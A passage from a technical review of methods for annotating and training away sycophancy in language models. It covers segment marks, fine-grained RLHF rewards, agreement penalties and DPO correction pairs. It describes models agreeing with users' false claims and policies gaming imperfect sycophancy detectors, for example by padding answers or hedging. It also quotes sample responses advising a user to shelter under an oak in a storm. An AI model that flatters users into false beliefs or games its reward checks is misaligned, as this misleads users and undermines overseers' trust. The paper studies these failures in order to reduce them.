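Suppose the model had answered only, "Stay away from open water and metal fences until the storm has passed." Both pieces of advice are sound, and the response neither repeats the myth nor mentions the oak. A user who believes the oak is safe may still stand under it. The fault is a missing sentence, so the annotator has no words to mark.

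Researchers disagree on whether a response that neither agrees with a false claim nor corrects it is sycophantic. Chen and colleagues treat this silence as a separate failure. Shapira and colleagues describe the lack of a direct correction or clear counterargument as common to every form of sycophancy, but their formal measure scores only agreement, so it doesn't capture silence. *Sweet Talkers*, a 2026 paper on romantic advice, suggests that a model may avoid correcting a user who is objectively mistaken because it is too careful to respect the user's autonomy.

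Lai and colleagues count a therapist's failure to point out the child's error as a form of sycophancy, and they instruct GPT-4o to mark the smallest part of the response that contains it. If the therapist just continues the conversation, GPT-4o can only mark words that would be harmless elsewhere. Some of the marks behind the 43% average may be of this kind.

When a response says nothing about a false claim, segment corrections work better than segment marks because an annotator can insert the missing sentence, such as "Lightning can strike the same place more than once, so don't shelter under the oak." The original and the longer version then form a minimal-edit pair, but all the edited tokens are in the preferred response. A training method that puts extra weight only on edited tokens in the rejected response, like the one by Lai and colleagues, would have no tokens to give extra weight.

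### Acceptance of the user's framing

A model can also build a whole answer on the myth without stating it: "Of the trees nearby, choose the one that was hit most recently. If you can't tell, look for a long scar in the bark." Both sentences make sense only if an earlier strike protects a tree, though the second correctly describes how to recognise a struck tree. An annotator could mark both sentences, but the marks would locate the fault no better than a label on the whole response, and a correction would replace nearly every word.

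In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models giving personal advice accept the user's framing, meaning that they adopt the assumptions in a question without challenging them when they are problematic. In one example, a longboarder who has had bad falls and was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A human adviser replied that fear is healthy and useful, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. If accepting the framing was a fault here, all the strategies share it.

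On 3,027 such questions, eight models from 2025 or earlier accepted the framing in 90% of their responses on average, compared with 60% for human advisers. Most of the questions have no factual answer, so these rates don't measure sycophancy in the narrow sense. The human rate also suggests that it is often reasonable to go along with a question's assumptions. An annotator would have to judge the assumption before marking a response as wrong for accepting it.

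GPT-4o produced these results by giving each complete response a yes-or-no label. To check the labels, three annotators rated 150 responses for each type of behaviour. After a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements, their agreement reached a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.63, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. People can therefore agree fairly well that a response accepts a framing, but Cheng and colleagues did not ask the annotators to mark where it does so. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also notes that the categories came from theory and that it is unclear whether people perceive all of them as distinct.

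Framing falls under the narrow definition when the assumption behind it is a factual claim. Shapira and colleagues count a false belief as part of the prompt even if the user only implies it, for example by asking why the experts lie about climate change. A user who asked which of several struck trees is the safest would likewise be implying the myth that lightning never strikes the same place twice.

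### What an annotation guide would need

In all four cases, the correct marking depends on whether the user's claim is true, so annotators should see the claim written out and judge it true, false or uncertain before they mark the response. If the user only implied the claim, someone has to put it into words first. Without these steps, annotators may mark "You're right" when it is correct and miss the tree scars when they matter.

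Writing out the claim would also make it clearer whose belief is at issue. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that automatic judges sometimes judged that a response validated the user when it had validated someone else in the user's story. The researchers changed the instructions so they could check whom each judgement was about and what it was based on. Human annotators could make a similar mistake with a sentence like "Many people believe that lightning never strikes twice", which reports the myth without endorsing it.

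The guide would also need a category for missing corrections, applied to the response as a whole. Annotators would use it when the claim is false, the response doesn't contradict it, and they have found no explicit agreement to mark. Answers that accept a false framing could go in the same category, with a note stating the assumption. The label would record the type of fault but not its location. It should be limited to cases where the user needs the correction. Someone about to shelter under an oak needs to know that a claim about lightning is false, but someone who only wants the claim translated may not want it corrected.

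To find dependent text, annotators could first mark the false agreement, then reread every other sentence as if the model had corrected the claim and separately mark any that would now be false, unsafe or pointless. In the lightning response, the oak sentence fails this test but the water warning passes. In the response about the sun, the remark on the geocentric model fails, although it was true as written. With separate marks, researchers could report the sycophantic share of the lightning response both as 41% and as almost three quarters, and say what each figure includes.

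This last rule is the hardest for annotators to follow, because they have to notice the error and also work out the consequences of correcting it. The more text depends on the false claim, the more of the response has to be rewritten, and the more the resulting pair resembles an ordinary comparison of two responses.

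## Segment marks as rewards in reinforcement learning

Once annotators have marked the faulty sentences in a set of responses, developers can train a reward model to find similar faults in new responses and lower the reward at the point where each fault occurs. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach and tested it on toxic text and on long answers to factual questions, but neither test measured sycophancy. Other researchers have designed rewards to reduce sycophancy, but those give each response a single score.

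### What the workers marked

Wu and colleagues used factual questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer about 3,350 further questions. Fifteen crowd-workers who had passed a qualification task then checked the model's answers for three types of fault: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; facts that the passages contradicted or didn't support; and missing information.

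For the first two types, the workers highlighted the shortest faulty piece of text. If a passage contradicted the response, they also identified the contradicting sentence. They did not check whether irrelevant text was true. Missing information has no location in the response, so they marked the passage sentences that the response should have used. They then rewrote the response to remove every fault. About three quarters of the highlighted pieces were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and the rest contained factual errors. Workers rarely agreed on the exact boundaries, so the researchers converted the highlights into labels on larger units. They labeled whole sentences for factual accuracy and sub-sentences, the pieces between commas or semicolons, for relevance.

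For comparison, the same workers judged whole responses. Each task took about six minutes per question and cost about $1.65. The whole-response task covered all six pairs among four responses to each question, so these figures don't mean that marking a response is as quick as choosing between two.

### From marks to reward models

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model per type of fault. The relevance and factuality models classify each segment, giving it +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one. The completeness model scores the whole response. They trained it on pairs of responses in which one covered more of the information in the worker's rewritten version.

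An unmarked segment counted as "no error" in training. If an annotator overlooked the lightning myth, that would therefore train the factuality model to score the sentence as correct, and the policy would receive a reward for writing it. The one exception was sentences marked only as irrelevant, which the researchers left out of the factuality training because nobody had checked their facts. Developers could also leave out claims that an annotator judged "uncertain".

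They also dropped irrelevance marks shorter than five words. Most of these covered text with little information or came from overly strict workers. A similar filter on sycophancy marks would drop a mark on "You're right".

On held-out data, the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but a model that always answered "no error" would have done nearly as well, because about 68% of the sentences in the training data had no factual error. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly. A reward model trained on the workers' overall preferences was only 57.2% accurate, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity of judging a long response as a whole.

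### Where the rewards go

Each segment's reward goes on its last token. With $K$ reward models, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $L_k$ is the number of segments it scores, and $w_k$ is its weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ is 1 at the last token of the segment and 0 elsewhere. The final term is the usual per-token penalty for drifting from the reference model.

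The table applies this to the lightning response. The scores are invented, and the weights are those Wu and colleagues used for question answering: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Each sentence counts as one segment, and the drift penalty is left out. The response loses points for completeness because it never tells the user to go indoors.

| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Segment rewards | Single reward |
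|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Agrees with the myth | +1 | −1 | | −0.2 | 0 |
| (2) Calls the oak safe | +1 | −1 | | −0.2 | 0 |
| (3) Warns against open water | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The totals are equal, so only the placement of the rewards differs. Both totals are slightly positive despite the dangerous advice, because each sentence earns points for staying on topic.

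The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares these rewards with what it expected. A second network, the value model, predicts before each token how much reward is still to come. Write $V_t$ for that prediction. In simplified form, the credit for token $t$ is

$$A_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\rho^{\,t'-t}\big(r_{t'}+V_{t'+1}-V_{t'}\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the surprise at token $t'$, and $\rho$ is a number just below 1 that makes distant surprises count less. PPO makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

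Suppose the policy opens with the myth 30% of the time and with a correction otherwise. A correction gets a reward of 0.8 and the myth gets −0.2, so the value model predicts a reward of 0.5 for the first sentence. If the opening doesn't change the model's prediction for later sentences, the myth falls 0.7 short of the prediction. That shortfall affects the credit given to tokens in the first sentence but not in the later warning about open water, because credit is only passed back to earlier tokens. With $\rho$ at 0.95, the effect halves about every 14 tokens going back.

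A single reward arrives only at the last token, so the value model must learn from many complete responses that openings like "You're right" lead to lower total reward. If it learned this perfectly, its estimate would fall by the same amount at the myth. Segment rewards help because the value model has less to learn.

### Results on toxicity and question answering

The toxicity experiment tests this advantage almost in isolation. GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, continued web sentences known to provoke toxic text. All the rewards came from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. In the whole-response version, the model received a single reward of one minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the sentence version, it received a reward for each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it. These differences add up to the single reward, apart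 from a constant, so the sentence version adds no information about which responses are good.

Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. The average of these scores was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with one reward per continuation and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. The model trained with sentence rewards also learned faster and wrote more fluent text. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the result doesn't show how toxic human readers would have found the text. The researchers also tuned the two versions separately, and the drift penalty was three times as high for the single-reward version, which may explain part of the gap.

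The question-answering experiment compared marks with preferences, so the feedback differed in both content and placement. Human evaluators found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text after training on marks than after training on preferences. They rated the mark-trained model's answer as more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied.

The difference in overall quality was smaller. Evaluators preferred the mark-trained model in 61 of 200 examples (30.5%) and the preference-trained model in 49 (24.5%), and called the other 90 (45%) a tie. The gap could easily be due to chance.

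Automatic scoring gave a similar result. The factuality model passed 81.6% of sentences after training on marks, 78.1% after training on preferences and 74.9% before either kind of training. The share of sub-sentences without a relevance error was 51.3% after training on marks, the same as before, and 48.2% after training on preferences. These scores are biased towards the mark-trained policy, because it was trained with the same reward models that produced them.

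Changing the reward weights revealed a trade-off. When the researchers removed the factuality model, the policy answered briefly, ignored the passages and invented more facts. Without the relevance model, it copied long stretches of the passages, and its average response grew from about 102 to 179 words or word pieces. A reward that only penalised false agreement could likewise teach a policy to avoid the user's claim altogether. The completeness reward could help because it can penalise a missing correction.

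Later work supports finer rewards for general response quality. A January 2025 update to *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) compares token-level rewards with a single reward in PPO training of Llama-3.1 8B. With GPT-4o as the judge, the token-level version scored 49.3 to 36.6 on Arena-Hard and 45.8 to 40.8 on AlpacaEval 2, two tests of how well a model answers open-ended requests. On MT-Bench, the scores were nearly equal, at 7.93 to 7.76.

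The follow-up study, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, argues that single tokens are too small to judge and that a reward model reading from left to right scores the start of a word before it has the rest. It also expresses doubt that people can score the segments of a summary or a dialogue directly, since whole texts are easier to compare. The weak performance of Wu and colleagues' preference-based reward model weakens this objection. For sycophancy, at least, annotators could judge a sentence by a fairly concrete criterion, namely whether it affirms the user's false claim.

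Local rewards can also come from sources other than human marks. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers on a model's internal activity to flag claims the model may have invented, then rewards the model in training for correcting them. The method targets invented facts, whether or not a user suggested them.

### Rewards aimed at sycophancy

A developer who can detect agreement with a false claim could simply subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues calculate how many. Their aim is to stop training from raising the agreement rate while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that exactly one policy does this, and that it comes from replacing the reward on false-claim prompts with

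$$r(x,y)-\lambda^*(x)\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda^*(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $A$ marks agreement and $\eta$ is the strength of optimisation, as in the amplification formula, which also defines $m_1$ and $m_0$. If agreeing with the lightning myth always earns one point more than correcting it, the penalty is one point, and the agreement rate stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing responses equally, so the reward differences among them don't change, and neither do those among corrections.

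The right penalty depends on how strongly the training optimises for reward. In the earlier example, where agreement earns 1, most corrections earn 0 and one correction in ten earns 5, the penalty is about 0.37 at an optimisation strength of 0.1. At a strength of 1, no penalty is needed because the excellent corrections already make agreement less frequent.

This penalty only prevents agreement from increasing. A developer who wants less than 30% agreement has to subtract more. In the simple example, a two-point penalty would bring the rate down to 14%. Since a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement constant on average. They did not test either version in training.

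In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a penalty of similar form. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic responses from a weighted sum of a reward model's internal activity. The new reward was $R-\lambda S$, where $R$ is the original reward and $S$ is the probe's score. They set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward among responses to the same prompt.

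The researchers trained the probe on about 400 examples. In some, the model agreed with the user on a matter of opinion. Training on these alone would have taught the probe to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round, so the researchers added questions with right answers and labelled responses to these sycophantic only if both the user and the model were wrong. The chosen probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

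To test for flattery, Papadatos and Freedman had a model comment on 300 poems, with the user saying that he liked or disliked each one, and GPT-4 judged how positive the comments were. They used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses rather than reinforcement learning. As N grew, the comments followed the user's taste more closely under the original reward from a model called UltraRM, and less closely under the new reward. With another reward model, Starling-RM, even the original reward reduced flattery, and adding the penalty reduced it further. The test did not measure how often the model would endorse a false claim.

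Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, come closer to that. They built 800 groups of training prompts, each with two opposing sets of evidence on a question. The simulated user always asserted the same opinion, in roles ranging from a student to a Nobel laureate. The policy had to follow the evidence regardless of this opinion. An automatic classifier judged whether a response implied or contradicted the answer the model gave without the user's remark. The reward, which had five terms, used these classifications.

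| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Main change when removed (Llama-3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Rewards not contradicting the answer given without pressure | Shift under pressure rises from 0.031 to 0.155 |
| Context fidelity | Rewards implying that answer | Match with that answer falls from 0.182 to 0.093 |
| Position consistency | Rewards siding with evidence that opposes the user | Difference between answers to opposing evidence falls from 0.421 to 0.243 |
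| Agreement penalty | Penalises hedging and implying the user's opinion | Agreement and hedging rise from 0 to 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | Rewards the right answer in mathematics and physics | Match with the answer given without pressure falls from 0.182 to 0.152 |

The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so only the other terms protect warranted agreement. The removal tests are also less independent than they look because each measure closely resembles the term it tests.

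On an outside test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models. For Llama-3.1 8B, it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. The test comes close to measuring sycophancy in the narrow sense, but without the error rate on the same questions asked neutrally, we can't tell how many of the remaining errors come from deference. Acceptance of a user's framing did not improve. Mohsin and colleagues attribute this to training on authority claims and not on doubtful premises.

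Their own measures warrant more caution. The results for the trained Llama-3.1 are identical on factual and opinion questions, which suggests a copying error, and they interpret the context-fidelity measure one way in the main text and the opposite way in the appendix.

A reward can also reduce deference without a detector of agreement. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each true-or-false question many times and predict how the other answers would divide. An answer received a higher reward if it was more common than the group had predicted. Training did not use the correct answers. Under pressure from the user, the share of answers that flipped fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. These results matched those of two methods that train on correct answers. There is no faulty segment to find within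 a one-word answer, so large gains on such tests are possible without segment feedback. These gains give little evidence of how a model would handle a paragraph that mixes a myth with sound advice.

### Adding position to an agreement penalty

These rewards separate agreement from other qualities, such as helpfulness or fidelity to evidence, but they don't record where in the response the agreement occurs. Mohsin et al. and Mytsyk et al. both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and credits each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same credit, so a low score caused by the myth also counts against the open-water warning, as in DPO.

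The toxicity experiment suggests how to add position. Let $A_j$ measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly the response endorses the user's false claim after its first $j$ sentences, with $A_0=0$. Sentence $j$ then receives the reward

$$\lambda\,(A_{j-1}-A_j)$$

In the lightning response, the measure might be 0.6 after the myth, 0.9 after the advice about the oak and still 0.9 after the warning. The three rewards would then be $-0.6\lambda$, $-0.3\lambda$ and zero. If a later sentence retracted the agreement, the measure would fall and that sentence would receive a positive reward.

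The sentence rewards add up to $-\lambda A$, the same total as a single penalty on the whole response. Under ideal optimisation, both versions therefore produce the same policy, and the sentence version only speeds up training. Human marks change that policy only if they make the detector more accurate. They might do this by teaching it to recognise that the oak sentence depends on the myth, which a label on the whole response would not show.

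Papadatos and Freedman's probe already gives some information about where sycophancy occurs in a response. For free-form answers, they averaged the reward model's activations over all tokens before applying the probe. Because the probe is linear, its score for the response equals the average of its scores for the tokens, so a developer could add up the token scores in each sentence. They showed the token scores for one response to a question about personal values, in which "authenticity" and "integrity" were scored among the least sycophantic words. One example doesn't establish that the scores reliably locate false agreement, but comparing them with human segment marks would be a good way to check.

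### Exploiting an imperfect detector

Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector of agreement will make mistakes, and that a model trained against it may exploit them. Users often imply their beliefs, and the line between neutral wording and mild endorsement is hard to draw.

Suppose a policy agrees with the myth 30% of the time, the original reward favours agreement by one point, and the detector imposes a two-point penalty but misses one agreeing response in ten, leaving those responses with their one-point advantage. At an optimisation strength of 1, the true agreement rate falls to about 21%, compared with 14% for a perfect detector. At a strength of 3, it rises to 47%, but the detector flags only 1% of responses because it misses almost all the remaining agreement. Best-of-32 sampling, as in Papadatos and Freedman's test, puts limited pressure on a detector, so their result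 doesn't show that the probe would still work in longer training.

Mohsin and colleagues ran into a different kind of exploitation in an early version, where the policy drifted towards short, hedging replies averaging fewer than 60 tokens. The replies in each group earned nearly the same reward, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. In response, the researchers gave no reward to replies under 60 words, fine-tuned the policy on evidence-based answers first, and raised the drift penalty.

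If the score is an average over sentences, like the probe's, a policy can lower it by adding neutral sentences that score near zero, without removing the high-scoring myth sentence. Summing over sentences prevents this, but false alarms then add up. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of sound sentences would flag at least one sentence in about a third of sound 20-sentence answers. A policy could avoid these penalties by writing less, or by leaving out sentences that only report a myth, which a detector could mistake for agreement.

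Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on responses from the original policy, then kept the models fixed during reinforcement learning. As a policy changes, it may agree with users in ways that the annotators never saw. Collecting new marks on its current responses would expose some of these, if the annotators notice agreement that the detector has missed.

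## Segment corrections as pairs for direct preference optimisation

A developer who has corrections as well as marks does not need a reward model. Suppose an annotator rewrites the first two sentences of the lightning response, so that it reads, "Lightning can strike the same place more than once. The oak is not safe; go into a building or a closed car. Do stay away from open water, though." The developer can then use DPO to train directly on the minimal-edit pair of this version and the original.

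Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, explain why such pairs might teach more than ordinary comparisons. They divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the quality that people care about, such as truth. $Y_s$ covers shallow features that happen to be more common in the preferred responses in the data, such as frequent use of certain words, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. If the preferred responses are usually longer, a policy can lower its loss by writing more without learning anything about lightning. A correction leaves most of the response unchanged, so the pair should differ mainly in $Y_p$.

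A correction pair isolates an error only if the editor changes little else. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-turbo revised responses by a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to 32,000 prompts. One revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. On average, a revision differed from the original by 1,108 single-character changes. DPO training on these pairs lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters, compared with 341 when GPT-4-turbo only chose between two of the model's own responses. An annotator allowed to change only what is false would introduce fewer unrelated differences for the model to learn.

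Minimal-edit pairs also change what DPO does to the shared words. A shared token before the first edit follows the same text in both responses, so its two terms in the loss cancel. After the first edit, shared words follow different text, so their terms no longer cancel exactly. In the lightning pair, training makes "open water" more likely after the correction and less likely after the myth. This is better than the earlier pair of separately written responses, where the warning appeared only in the rejected response and training made it less likely. But the two lightning responses differ from the first word, so none of their shared words cancel exactly. The same is true for any response that opens with "You're right".

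*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes a stricter form of the loss. It treats the text before the error as part of the prompt and compares only the faulty span with its replacement. Later text doesn't affect the loss, so the advice about the oak would need its own pair. The paper gives the formula but leaves the experiment to future work.

### Correcting invented details in image descriptions

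Yu and colleagues tested corrections on hallucination rather than sycophancy. Their starting model, Muffin, often invents details when it answers questions about images. Annotators corrected its responses to about 1,400 prompts. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The annotators could see the image, which makes checking a description easier than checking a claim about lightning from memory.

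To give the corrected words more influence, Yu and colleagues changed how DPO scores a response. In their version, dense DPO, the score is

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

with $N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$. Here $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ are the corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is a weight above 1. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer responses from getting higher scores. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

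If a response has 20 unchanged and 5 corrected tokens, the corrected part carries 5/25 of the weight, or 20%, in ordinary DPO. With $\gamma=5$, the value Yu and colleagues used, $N$ is 45 and the corrected part carries 25/45, or 56%.

Dividing by $N$ has a side effect when the two versions differ in length. If the annotator replaces five faulty tokens with eight correct ones, $N$ is 45 for the rejected response and 60 for the preferred one. A shared word before the first edit then has a weight of 1/60 in the preferred response and 1/45 in the rejected one, so its terms no longer cancel, and training pushes it down a twentieth as strongly as a faulty token.

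Human annotators then checked the trained models' responses to 146 test questions. The table gives the share of responses with at least one invented detail. Other researchers had trained LLaVA-RLHF with about 10,000 whole-response labels.

| Model | Any type | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| Muffin, fine-tuned on human answers about images | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
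| The same, plus corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| The same, plus corrections with dense DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6% | 37.7% | 17.8% | 18.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% fall in hallucination, covers only objects, for which the rate fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Across all types of hallucination, the relative fall is about 26%.

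The number of whole responses with an invented detail fell by 28, from 109 to 81. Fine-tuning on a public set of human answers, before any corrections, accounts for 14 of the 28. Training on the corrections with ordinary DPO accounts for 11, and the extra weight on corrected words for three. Compared with ordinary DPO, dense DPO did better on positions, worse on numbers and no differently on objects. With so few test questions, its overall advantage could easily be chance. The evidence that the corrections themselves helped is stronger, because fine-tuning alone had not reduced invented objects.

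The comparison with 10,000 whole-response labels is loose, because LLaVA-RLHF started from a different model and was trained with PPO. In a closer test, Yu and colleagues trained their own model, Muffin, on 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF labels instead of the corrections. About 200 corrections were enough to match the resulting rate of invented details. This comparison was still uneven, because the corrections were made to Muffin's own responses, while the labels came from another project and presumably concerned another model's responses. When Yu and colleagues used the Muffin corrections to train a different model, LLaVA, its rate of invented details fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, so part of the benefit may come from correcting a model's own mistakes.

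One of their tests measures an error that loosely resembles sycophancy. Models tend to report objects that usually belong in a scene, such as a person in a street, even when the image has none. The scene suggests something untrue, as a user's false claim does. Typical scenes raised the corrected model's rate of such errors by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 5.0 to 9.2 points for four other models. But the comparison leaves out Muffin, so we can't tell how much the corrections contributed.

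Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model. The share of responses with invented details rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They suggest that the model learned to describe details it could not perceive. A correction that states an obscure fact might likewise teach a model to make claims about things it hasn't learned. This is another reason to collect corrections on facts that the model gets right when the question is neutral.

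### Letting the model write the correction

Correcting a fault takes more knowledge and effort than marking it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people mark the faults, and the model that wrote the response rewrites it.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered demanding questions about reviews, news articles, encyclopedia pages and research papers. Annotators saw two answers to each question, along with the source document. They highlighted the spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. The dataset has 277 annotated responses with 1,303 disliked spans, about 4.7 per response, and only 145 liked spans.

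The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone, an increase of 9%. Reading two long answers closely enough to compare them probably takes most of the time either way. An answer as short as the lightning response takes less time to read, so marking could add proportionally more.

The model then received its response, the marks and the reasons, and was told to fix the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. This produced a chain of versions $a^0, a^1, \dots, a^*$, from the original to the full rewrite. CH-Wang and colleagues built preference pairs from the chain in several ways and compared the trained models by Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

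| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on full rewrites only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

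By the human ratings, the model trained on all stepwise edits would beat the one trained on ordinary choices about 73% of the time and the one trained on full rewrites about 53% of the time. These ratings rest on only 263 comparisons among seven models. The 95% interval puts ordinary choices between 4 and 247 points behind stepwise edits, so that difference is just significant. The interval for full rewrites runs from 155 points behind to 52 ahead, so that difference is not significant. The model judge's 2,898 comparisons also showed no significant difference between full rewrites and stepwise edits.

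Full rewrites did about as well as local corrections, which weakens the case for local pairs. A full rewrite differs from the original in several places, so DPO has much the same credit assignment problem as with an ordinary comparison. Most of the gain may therefore come from revision. An annotator comparing two independent samples usually has to weigh the strengths of one against those of the other, whereas a revised response is supposed to be better on every point the annotator raised.

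The reduced sample of stepwise edits suggests the opposite. It performed as well as the full rewrites with the same number of pairs, although each of its pairs fixes one span and a full rewrite fixes nearly five. However, all the edit-based models had been fine-tuned on the full rewrites before preference training, so their training had already included every fix. Pairs with only the first edit are just as local, but the model judge rated them far lower. Single edits seem to work better when they cover faults throughout a response.

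The ordinary-choice model did not get that preliminary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning alone left the rating unchanged, so it was probably not a large advantage, but it may have prepared the model for the next stage. More seriously, no model was trained on rewrites made without human marks, so the experiment can't show how much the marks added beyond the improvements Llama would have made if simply asked to revise.

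None of this work measured sycophancy, and the procedure could make sycophancy worse. The listed reasons for disliking a span include both factual error and "I just disagree with it". An annotator who believes the lightning myth could give the second reason for disliking a correct sentence. The instructions then tell the model to address the user's dislikes, and a model that gives way under pressure might replace the truth with the myth. The myth would then become the preferred response in the training pair. For factual claims, developers would need to check the user's claim first and reject rewrites that contradict what they find.

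### When both responses become less probable

CH-Wang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO could fail catastrophically on stepwise pairs, and they chose a different loss for all the edit-based models. One likely cause is that DPO rewards only the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 20%. If the preferred response falls to 10% and the rejected one to 1%, the loss goes down, although the policy now gives the preferred response half as often. The other 29 percentage points have gone to responses outside the pair.

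Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The loss falls, but so does the probability of the preferred responses. This can be harmless if the probability moves to other wordings of the same answer, but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. In their simplest experiment, a model read a statement and answered in one token whether it agreed. They trained it on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

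So training on two ways of disagreeing made the model more likely to agree with statements from a personality test for language models. This is uncomfortably close to sycophancy, but it isn't sycophancy because the statements weren't a user's false claims.

A toy calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose a network represents each answer by two numbers, one for the strength of its disagreement and one for its plainness. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the network's internal state along the difference between them, (−1, 1). Each answer's score changes by the dot product of its two numbers with that movement. Half a step in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1.5, but raises that of "Yes" by 1.5. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 60%, 30% and 10%, they become 41%, 8%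 and 51%. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but moving away from strong disagreement has also moved the network towards agreement.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues predict displacement from the internal states that the model produces while processing each response. Write $H(y)$ for the sum of these states over the tokens of $y$. Their similarity score is

$$\langle H(y_w),H(y_l)\rangle-\|H(y_w)\|^2$$

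where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two sets of states point the same way. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. In the groups with the highest scores, the preferred responses lost the most probability, and in those with the lowest scores they gained.

Edit distance did not predict displacement in these tests, although earlier researchers had blamed small edit distances for it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute displacement to similarity between responses but measure that similarity differently. The disagreement matters for corrections, which produce small edit distances by design. Razin and colleagues used general preference datasets, whose responses were mostly written separately, so their tests probably included few pairs as similar as a correction and its original.

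Their formula suggests that adding text and deleting text have different effects. If the two responses had identical sums, the score would be zero. In current models, the internal states of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so adding text to the preferred response tends to push the score below zero, while deleting text from it tends to push the score above zero. If the theory holds for such close pairs, inserting a missing correction of the myth is safer than deleting "You're right" and leaving the rest.

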